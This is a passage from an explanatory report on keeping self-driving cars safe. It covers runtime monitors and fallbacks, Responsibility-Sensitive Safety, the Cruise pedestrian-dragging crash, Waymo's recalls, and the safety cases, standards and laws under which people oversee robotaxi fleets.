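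Musau and colleagues tested the monitor on one-tenth-scale racing cars, both real and simulated. In the simulation they compared three controllers: a neural network that steered from camera images, a program that followed a fixed line, and a program that steered towards the widest gap. The cars drove at up to 1.5 metres per second among other cars, with and without obstacles on the track. Each controller did 60 one-minute runs without the monitor and 60 with it.

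| Controller | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 41 | 12 |
| Fixed line | 34 | 0 |
| Widest gap | 6 | 10 |

The monitor greatly reduced collisions for the first two controllers but increased them for the third. With the monitor on, the third controller crashed ten times, always at the lowest speed and in settings where it had never crashed without the monitor. The fallback was a slower version of the same gap-seeking program, and Musau and colleagues had not proved that it was safe. A Simplex system with a poor fallback can cause crashes that the original controller would have avoided.

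In later experiments, Musau and colleagues eliminated the remaining collisions by making the monitor look further ahead, but the fallback then drove much more of the time. Uncertainty also makes the fallback drive more. When the monitor had the car's exact position and an exact model of its mechanics, it let the neural network drive about 80% of the time. When it had to estimate the position and allow for 45% uncertainty in the model, it let the network drive less than 2% of the time.

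### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A monitor also has to assume some limit on what other drivers will do. If any nearby car might swerve at any moment, nowhere on a busy motorway is safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They work at Mobileye, a company that makes driver assistance and self-driving systems. RSS starts from five rules:

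1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't take the right of way if another driver hasn't given it.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

RSS then turns these rules into conditions that a computer can check. For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

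or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- *v*: the speed of the rear car
- *u*: the speed of the front car
- *ρ* (rho): the rear car's response time, from when the gap becomes unsafe until it brakes
- *a*: the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time
- *b*: the least that the rear car will brake afterwards
- *B*: the most that the front car might brake

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car also moves forward before it stops.

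Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The last column uses the average human takeover time.

| | *ρ* = 0.5 s | *ρ* = 2 s | *ρ* = 2.72 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear car, before braking | 15 m | 64 m | 89 m |
| Rear car, while braking | 120 m | 145 m | 157 m |
| Front car, while braking | −56 m | −56 m | −56 m |
| Minimum distance | 79 m | 152 m | 190 m |

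A slow response increases the required distance in two ways, because the rear car travels further before it brakes and may also be going faster when it starts braking. The braking assumptions matter just as much. If the rear car could also be assumed to brake at 8 m/s², a response time of half a second would require only 19 metres. The lower braking rate assumed for the rear car represents comfortable braking, so the car can normally brake somewhat harder.

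Under RSS, when the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car may do anything during the response time except accelerate by more than *a*. It must then brake by at least *b* until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must stay stopped while the distance is unsafe.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't brake harder than *B* or reverse. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car first accelerates and then brakes more gently. The gap is smallest either at the start or once both have stopped, and the formula keeps it above zero at both times. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for the lengthwise direction with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. For two cars driving towards each other, the safe distance is the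 sum of both stopping distances, including the distance each car covers during its response time.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains that RSS fits easily into the Simplex architecture. The decision module checks the distance, and if it is unsafe, the fallback brakes as RSS prescribes. If the distance becomes safe again, the learned system can resume driving. Each of the many types of situation, such as a junction or a merging lane, needs its own rule and proof. But a company can use the rules it already has and let the learned system handle other situations without a guarantee.

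### Monitoring more than collisions

A monitor that checks only for collisions won't flag a car running a red light at an empty junction. In *REDriver*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) built a monitor that checks a car's plans against formulas that encode Chinese traffic laws, and added it to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.

REDriver scores each plan by how close it comes to breaking a law. If the score falls below a threshold, REDriver finds the first point where it does so and changes the planned position or speed there. In one example, the plan would have taken the car 0.75 metres past the stop line as the light turned red. REDriver moved the position planned for the six-second mark back by 7.7 metres, and Apollo then worked out the steering and braking from the corrected plan.

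Sun and colleagues tested REDriver at three simulated junctions where Apollo often broke traffic-light laws. The table shows how many runs out of 100 complied.

| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, best threshold | REDriver, most cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined junction | 40 | 99 | 81 |
| Single-direction junction | 18 | 96 | 24 |
| T-junction, heavy traffic | 45 | 55 | 39 |

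The middle column shows REDriver's results at the best of 13 thresholds, which are somewhat better than a threshold chosen in advance would give. Each check took less than 12 milliseconds. A car at 30 metres per second travels about a third of a metre in that time. At the T-junction, Apollo's own emergency stop sometimes overrode the corrected plan.

REDriver also reduced Apollo's unnecessary stops. At the first two junctions, Apollo had often stopped at a green light when it could have gone. At the double-lined junction, REDriver got it moving and cut the average trip from 71 seconds to about 45. High thresholds made REDriver change too many plans, up to half of them at the T-junction, which caused new mistakes. REDriver has no physical model of the car, so unlike a proven fallback, it can't guarantee that a corrected plan is safe.

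A car can also drive safely to the wrong place, such as a street that the fire service has closed. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested a monitor for such mistakes. In a highway simulator, they gave cars faulty commands to skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use too much of their fuel budget. The monitor predicted the effects of each command several steps ahead. If it predicted that the command would make the car unsafe or the trip impossible, a fallback slowed the car and kept it in its lane.

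Over 108 runs, the monitor raised the share of successful trips from 44% to 73%. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving hazards left the share at 44% and detected none of the faulty routes. When the new monitor looked only one or two steps ahead instead of four, the success rate was just over 50%, even though the monitor used the fallback about three times as often.

Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 trips that still failed. The fallback activated in all of them, and the monitor missed the route problem or detected it late in only nine. Heavy traffic was a factor in 21 of the failures. Slowing down in the same lane often isn't enough to rescue a trip, so these cars needed a better fallback more than earlier warnings.

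### What a monitor can get wrong

Most of these monitors rely on the same sensors and perception software as the system they check. If the software doesn't detect a pedestrian, the monitor can't apply the distance formula to them. REDriver assumes that the sensor data are accurate.

One remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend detecting every object with at least two independent sensing systems. Suppose each system misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both systems miss one pedestrian in 100 million. But if 1% of one system's misses have a cause that also makes the other fail, such as thick fog, both miss about one in a million, a hundred times as many.

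Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also use this redundancy to reduce the amount of testing needed. They calculate that it would take about a billion hours of driving to show a rate of one death per billion hours, but that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough for their design. The lower figure depends on the sensing systems rarely failing together.

The Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off before the Tempe crash, was a second system of this kind, with its own radar and software.

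The assumptions about other drivers can also be wrong. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the required distance in the half-second example rises from 79 to 90 metres. A car following at 79 metres could then hit it, unless it braked harder than the rule assumes. RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes a crash, so a neighbour could still swerve into it, whatever following distance it keeps.

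If cars assumed the worst about everyone, traffic would almost stop. The required distance would be 135 metres if the front car could stop instantly. With cars 5 metres long, each lane could then carry about 770 cars an hour. It could carry nearly 1,300 at 79 metres and about 1,660 with the two-second gap that drivers often learn to leave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the braking and acceleration limits, which would mean officially deciding how much risk to accept to keep traffic moving. Cars could use different limits on wet or icy roads. Hasuo notes that letting the fallback swerve as well as brake would also allow shorter distances.

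### Situations that the system does not recognise

Failures are harder for a monitor to detect when the driving system misreads a scene without any sign of trouble. Koopman lists detecting such situations extremely reliably as the first challenge for robotaxi developers. A neural network produces an answer for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data, and may do so with high confidence.

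*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the situation itself. For example, a cyclist approaching a fork may go left or right, and even a network trained on a million cyclists can't predict with certainty which way. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when a network's training data contains no horse-drawn carriages, and more training data can reduce it. A detector of unfamiliar situations has to measure epistemic uncertainty without raising an alarm whenever a cyclist might turn either way.

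A monitor can measure how much several neural networks disagree. In HG-DAgger (Kelly et al.), collisions in simulation were more common when disagreement was high. A monitor can also compare different sensors. If the laser sensor detects a solid object where the camera software detects an empty road, at least one of them is wrong.

Both methods can miss unfamiliar situations, because the networks or the sensors may agree on a wrong answer. The wet concrete that trapped two companies' robotaxis was flat, so a laser sensor might well have matched a camera in detecting no obstacle. Developers can test a detector on unusual scenes they have thought of, but the results don't show how well it handles scenes nobody anticipated.

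False alarms are a problem too, because unfamiliar situations are rare. Waymo's cars spend about 200,000 hours a week on the road, so a detector that checks once a second would make 720 million checks a week. Suppose it raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, and the cars meet an unfamiliar situation every 10,000 miles, or 400 times a week. If the detector catches 95% of these situations, it would raise 7,200 false alarms and 380 real ones each week, and miss the other 20 situations. These rates are invented, but they show why a detector that is right in nearly every check could still be wrong in 19 out of 20 alarms.

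The car has to respond to an alarm, but Koopman describes responding safely to a situation it was not trained for as "nearly paradoxical". Designers have to choose the response before they know what the situation will be, and they usually make the car slow down and stop.

### Whether a stopped car is a safe car

SAE's standard defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition reached to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that, despite the name, the risk only has to be lower, not as low as possible.

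A car that stops in the middle of a junction may well meet this definition, as long as it is stable and stopping made a crash less likely. SAE adds that the right condition depends on the type of failure, the operational design domain and the circumstances at the time. According to *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), a stop in the car's path can be a minimal risk condition if the driving system makes the stop, but the same stop counts as "failure mitigation" if that system has lost its power or computing and something else stops the car.

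Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS (2022), a research centre on law and the internet, proposed splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the best the automated system can manage. The expected condition is what it should manage, given the state of the rest of the vehicle and the road. Smith proposed that the expected condition should, at a minimum, be outside any active traffic lane, unless the vehicle or the road makes that impossible. A system that can't reach the expected condition has failed, even if stopping in the lane was the best it could do.

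| What happened | Attainable | Expected | Has the automated system failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane | No |
| A blizzard or crash blocks a narrow road | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane | No |
| A collision with a deer destroys key sensors | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder | Yes |

In the San Francisco blackout, some Waymo cars appeared to stop in junctions while waiting for remote assistance. By Smith's standard, the system failed if such a car was in working order and had a clear way out, because the car was expected to stop beyond the junction and out of traffic. If other stranded cars had boxed it in, the stop could meet the standard.

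Smith argues that level 4 makes little sense without such a minimum, because if a minimal risk condition is whatever the system can manage, every system that can stop will always reach one. He suggests that a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. He admits that the proposal has a practical difficulty, because it isn't always clear whether a part such as the brakes belongs to the automated system or to the rest of the vehicle.

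### The Cruise crash

A car has to move to reach the roadside, sometimes just after something has gone wrong. On 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco while moving to the roadside. Koopman reconstructed the events from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman was crossing against the signal.

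| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk. The robotaxi keeps accelerating because it predicts that she will be out of its way in time. |
| −4.7 | She has crossed the robotaxi's lane but stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 22 mph. |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi stops tracking her reliably. |
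| −0.8 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer, at 19 mph. |
| 0 | It hits her and wrongly identifies the collision as a side impact. |
| 0.2 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It stops, with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over. |
| 5.8 | It detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down. |
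| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. |

Before the impact, the software had mostly lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but it detected something in the road ahead and braked because it might be a person. A monitor can apply this kind of simple check to objects it doesn't recognise. The check helped, but it came too late to prevent the impact. The investigators found that the car would have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane.

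The fallback then made her injuries worse. The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, which might have been reasonable after a side impact. It started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, too soon for anyone to intervene. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact and saw a video of her landing on the bonnet, but the car was already moving. One of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The car could have dragged her up to 30 metres if the slipping wheel had not stopped it.

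The investigators found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense, and Koopman concludes that safety work has to cover gaps in a design as well as broken parts. The investigators also accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

In Simplex terms, Cruise's fallback was to pull over, which was safe only if the path to the kerb was clear and nobody was under the car, and nothing reliably checked those conditions before the manoeuvre started. The software had recently been tracking a pedestrian just ahead, which was evidence that someone might be under the car, but it had no rule that connected her disappearance with the impact.

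*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the car should have waited for remote confirmation before moving. People are much better suited to this decision than to emergency braking, because the car has already stopped and a remote assistant can take half a minute to look at the video. But waiting leaves the car in a traffic lane, where another vehicle might hit it, and requires someone to be free to answer.

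Smith's minimum standard doesn't necessarily conflict with this. A person trapped under the car is arguably part of the driving environment and prevents the car from reaching the shoulder safely. But the software can't apply that exception if it doesn't detect the person. A more cautious rule would keep the car in place after any impact that might involve a pedestrian, until someone has checked. After the Santa Monica collision, the Waymo car stayed in its lane until a remote assistant directed it to the kerb.

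## Human approval of software releases and of where cars may drive

Robotaxi companies and regulators increasingly want people to decide whether each software version as a whole, including the driving policy, its monitor and its fallback, is good enough to put on the road. People also decide which roads the cars may use, in what weather, and how many cars may run. The cars then handle every manoeuvre themselves.

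### One decision for millions of miles

Suppose 50 people each spend 40 hours reviewing a new software version, which then stays in use for four weeks. Waymo's cars drive about 16 million miles in that time, so the review takes less than half a second of human work per mile. A safety driver spends 180 seconds on each mile, and Waymo's remote assistants spend up to 11 seconds. If the fleet grew tenfold on the same kinds of road, the review would take no longer.

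In exchange, nobody is there to prevent a particular crash. A safety driver's lapse also affects only one car, while a mistake in a release affects every car that runs it. The number of incidents that a fault causes is roughly

*r* × *M* × *T*

where *r* is how often the fault causes an incident per mile, *M* is the number of miles the fleet drives in a week, and *T* is the number of weeks until every car has a fix. If a fault causes one incident per million miles and the fleet drives four million miles a week, eight weeks' delay means 32 incidents. In a fleet five times the size, the same delay means 160.

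A larger fleet reveals a fault sooner because incidents happen more often. But more cars don't speed up the work of finding the cause, writing a fix and testing it, so a slow correction does more harm as the fleet grows. People can limit that harm by keeping the cars away from the dangerous situation until the fix is ready.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A good one also lists doubts that would defeat a claim if true, which safety engineers call defeaters. The fragment below is invented, but the doubt in it is based on a fault that Waymo found in its own software in 2025.

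| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | After stopping for a school bus with flashing lights, the car stays stopped until the lights go off and the stop arms fold back. |
| Argument | The software recognises the signals reliably, and once it has done so, nothing else can make the car move. |
| Evidence | 3,000 simulated encounters without a violation, and tests with a real bus on a closed track. |
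| Doubt | Another part of the software, which keeps the car from blocking buses, could make it drive off while children are still boarding. |

By the calculation RAND used for deaths, 3,000 encounters without a violation show only, with 95% confidence, that the car fails in fewer than about one encounter in 1,000. If the fleet met 2,000 stopped buses a week, a failure rate just under that limit would still mean about two violations a week.

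The result also applies only to encounters like the simulated ones. If every simulated bus leaves after ten seconds, the stops may be too short for the software to conclude that the car is in the way. To address this doubt, the company would have to test longer stops or change the design so that stopping for the bus always takes priority. A reviewer can raise this doubt without understanding how a neural network works internally.

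### What the standards ask for

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, covers the whole safety case. It lists topics that the case for a vehicle without a human driver must address, and a company needs a reason to leave one out. It also calls for an independent assessment and for measurements on the road that would show when a claim in the case is no longer true. It doesn't set a pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate.

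ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm from a system in which nothing has broken, as in the Cruise crash. Developers must look for conditions that make the intended design behave dangerously, such as low sun or a bus that stands for an unusually long time. They must then reduce the risk from known conditions and show that the risk from those still unknown is acceptably low. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as watching a film in a level 2 car.

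ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the parts of a vehicle that use AI. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for each model, show that the training and test data cover the conditions the model will encounter, and keep checking the model after release. For the school bus, they might collect enough images of buses with the sun behind them and show that retraining has not made the model worse at recognising them.

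These standards don't give anyone the power to stop a release, but a government can require a safety case by law. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that wants to carry the public to describe a safety case covering faulty parts, the adequacy of the intended design, AI, cybersecurity and operations. The company must also name its operational design domain and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it.

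Companies must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. Testing over that distance can reveal a very bad system but is too short to show that a good one is safer than human drivers, so the decision depends mostly on the safety case.

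### Releasing a version in stages

A company can install a new software version on a few cars first and compare them with the rest of the fleet. If the new version does worse, the company can restore the old one, which engineers call a rollback. If it does well, the company installs it on more cars.

This works well for common faults. If a tenth of Waymo's fleet runs the new version, those cars drive about 400,000 miles a week. A fault that appears once every 10,000 miles would almost certainly show up on the first day. For a fault that appears once every million miles, the trial would have to run for seven and a half weeks before there was a 95% chance of it appearing at least once. By then, the company may have its next version ready.

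Incident reports are supposed to catch what the trial misses. US federal rules require companies to report crashes, which doesn't cover a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. California's new rules also require companies to report system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking, and they allow police to send a company a formal notice when one of its driverless cars commits a moving violation.

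### The school bus recall

Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it released a software version that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which is the source for most of the dates below.

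| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the faulty version, which reaches much of the fleet by mid-September. |
| 22 September | The first known violation occurs. Waymo finds it through its own monitoring. |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation. |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule. |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages. |
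| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to hold a recall. |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall of 3,067 cars. |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass stopped school buses in Austin. |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a second inquiry, into whether the fix was adequate. |

The last car received the fix 56 days after the first known violation. The recall came more than three weeks after that, so it changed nothing in the cars, but it did create a public account of the fault and a remedy that NHTSA could later question.

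A staged release would probably not have caught this fault quickly. Waymo knew of 12 police citations connected with it. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week, or roughly 18 million between mid-September and mid-November, so there was one citation per 1.5 million miles. At that rate, a trial on a tenth of the fleet would have taken about five months to reach a 95% chance of a citation. The police missed some violations, so close monitoring would have found the fault sooner. A simulation of a long bus stop might have found it before release.

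A rollback might have stopped the violations in October, since the behaviour first appeared with the August version. Waymo wrote a new fix instead and did not explain why. A rollback would also have removed the other improvements in that version.

The fix did not end the violations. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin school officials had counted at least three more by mid-December. The 12 January violation followed a remote assistant's wrong answer, a different problem from the one Waymo had fixed.

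Reuters reported in November 2026 that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. Violations did not necessarily become more frequent, because the faulty version was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the period afterwards could be several times as long, with a growing fleet. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), no rate can be calculated from the public record because the total count is hidden. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

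While engineers worked on the software, Waymo could have kept the cars away from school buses. Koopman writes that Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours and that Waymo refused. He adds that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used online tracking to avoid the buses. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer pointed to the company's record of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. But a car can be safer than human drivers overall and still be unfit for certain streets at certain hours. By Koopman's rough estimate, Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers did.

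Koopman also argues that if the fault was new, it weakens safety claims based on past mileage. Waymo confirmed in its filing that the behaviour was new.

### California's freeway restriction

On freeways, Waymo acted much sooner to keep its cars away from the danger, but its software fix was also inadequate. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

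A rollback could not have solved this problem, because the recall covered software going back to March 2022. Waymo began installing an update on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. Passenger rides resumed in late July. The update helped the cars recognize construction zones and made them slow down if they might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a zone, so its remedy still relied partly on people helping individual cars.

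The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

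On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Its cars continued to serve ordinary streets, and it kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

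To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV will review the evidence and can keep the restriction if it finds the fixes inadequate, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV has set no date for the cars' return.

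Later in November, Waymo issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One was for cars failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, a problem Waymo had already fixed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo still had no software fix for that problem at the end of the month, so its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

| Problem | First event | Cars kept away | Fix on every car | Did it recur? |
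|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | Waymo refused Austin's request | 17 November (56 days) | Yes |
| Bay Area construction zones | 18 May 2026 | 19 May (1 day) | 29 June (42 days) | Yes, from October |
| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | 11 November (up to 41 days) | None by 30 November | Not yet known |

People can restrict where cars drive much faster than they can correct the software, because they don't have to find the cause of a problem first. Waymo did this for flooded roads. According to NHTSA, it tightened the weather limits on its cars and updated their maps by 20 April 2026, while it worked on a software remedy.

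Restrictions can take effect even faster in an emergency. Under California's new rules, local officials can close an area to driverless cars electronically, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, far faster than Waymo answered them during the San Francisco blackout.

A restriction makes some passengers take longer routes or travel with a human driver instead. It is unknown whether the freeway ban makes travel safer overall, since the main comparisons of Waymo with human drivers leave out freeways. But construction workers had not agreed to take part in the experiment, and the DMV had already seen one fix fail.

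### Where the law puts the human

US federal law does not require a regulator to approve driving software before its release. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but include no driving test for an automated system. NHTSA can investigate after release and order a recall. *Product Safety, Investigations, and Recalls*, on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, described new federal rules and legislation as still under discussion in mid-2026.

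California adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing in some of them. The state decides which companies may operate and under what conditions, while the companies generally decide on individual software releases. Robotaxi companies need approval from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The DMV approved a larger area for Waymo in November 2025, but the CPUC (2026) did not approve the passenger safety plan for that area until 14 August 2026, almost nine months later.

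Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how a self-driving car behaves. The government must set safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. Under the Act, a car does not count as driving itself if someone is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A person in the driving seat may still have to take over when the car prompts them to. If nobody has that role, a licensed operator must be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

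The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 requires a manufacturer to show an approval authority its safety case and how it manages safety, and to keep reporting on the system after approval. Governments have six months from formal notification to object, so the regulation could not take effect before late December 2026. The United States has not joined the agreement under which countries recognise these approvals. It belongs to a parallel one that leaves each country to write the rules into its own law.

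The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, Article 14, does not apply directly to vehicles that need EU type approval, the official approval of a model before sale. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, and to override or stop it, but Article 2(2) exempts these vehicles from most of the Act.

Article 14 could still affect cars indirectly. When the European Commission writes new type-approval rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. If it interpreted oversight as the power to override each manoeuvre, people would often be too slow to use that power. It would be more realistic to require the power to stop a car remotely, withdraw a software version or close a road to the fleet.

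None of these laws requires a person to watch every driverless car continuously.

### Who checks the company's safety case

The most obvious weakness is that companies write their own safety cases. They know the system best, but they lose money if they delay a release. California's DMV may consult outside experts about a safety case, but the rules do not require it to. Requiring an independent review would help, though a reviewer could still overlook a doubt that the company missed.

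Regulators can also judge a safety case by what happens on the road. The DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways because they repeatedly entered construction zones, and it did not have to find the flaw in the software first. Waymo now has to show that it has solved the problem. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly.

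This works only if regulators learn what is happening. NHTSA's first school bus investigation began with a media report. The agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists that report and none from the manufacturer, although Waymo had identified a violation from the same day through its own monitoring. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its school buses have enforcement cameras. The same violations might have gone unnoticed in a city without those cameras.

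Staffing is less of an obstacle than it would be for live supervision, because regulators oversee companies instead of individual cars. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and six with permits to test without one. A small team can follow that many safety cases if it has the expertise and the data. But it also has to keep up with software that changes every few weeks, and new rules can take much longer than that. California began taking public comments on its latest rules in April 2025 and adopted them a year later.

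Koopman proposes an automatic response that would leave less to each regulator's judgment. A driverless fleet would collect penalty points for dangerous violations, as human drivers do, and enough points would force the company to stop operating or to avoid the situations where the violations occurred. The thresholds would have to account for mileage, since a fleet that drives four million miles a week will break more rules than any single driver. He also wants federal driving tests for school buses, red lights, stop signs, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings. He acknowledges that passing would not prove a car is safe, but the tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road.

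Approving software also does not prevent mistakes by remote assistants. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he would introduce a bill setting standards for remote staff's location, qualifications and connection latency, and for what companies must report about them. California already sets training and qualification requirements. A safety case can also cover remote staff if it includes how often they give wrong answers and how the car responds to them. With such a safety case, a reviewer could have asked Waymo, before the January violation in Austin, whether a single mistaken "No" was enough to send a car past a school bus.
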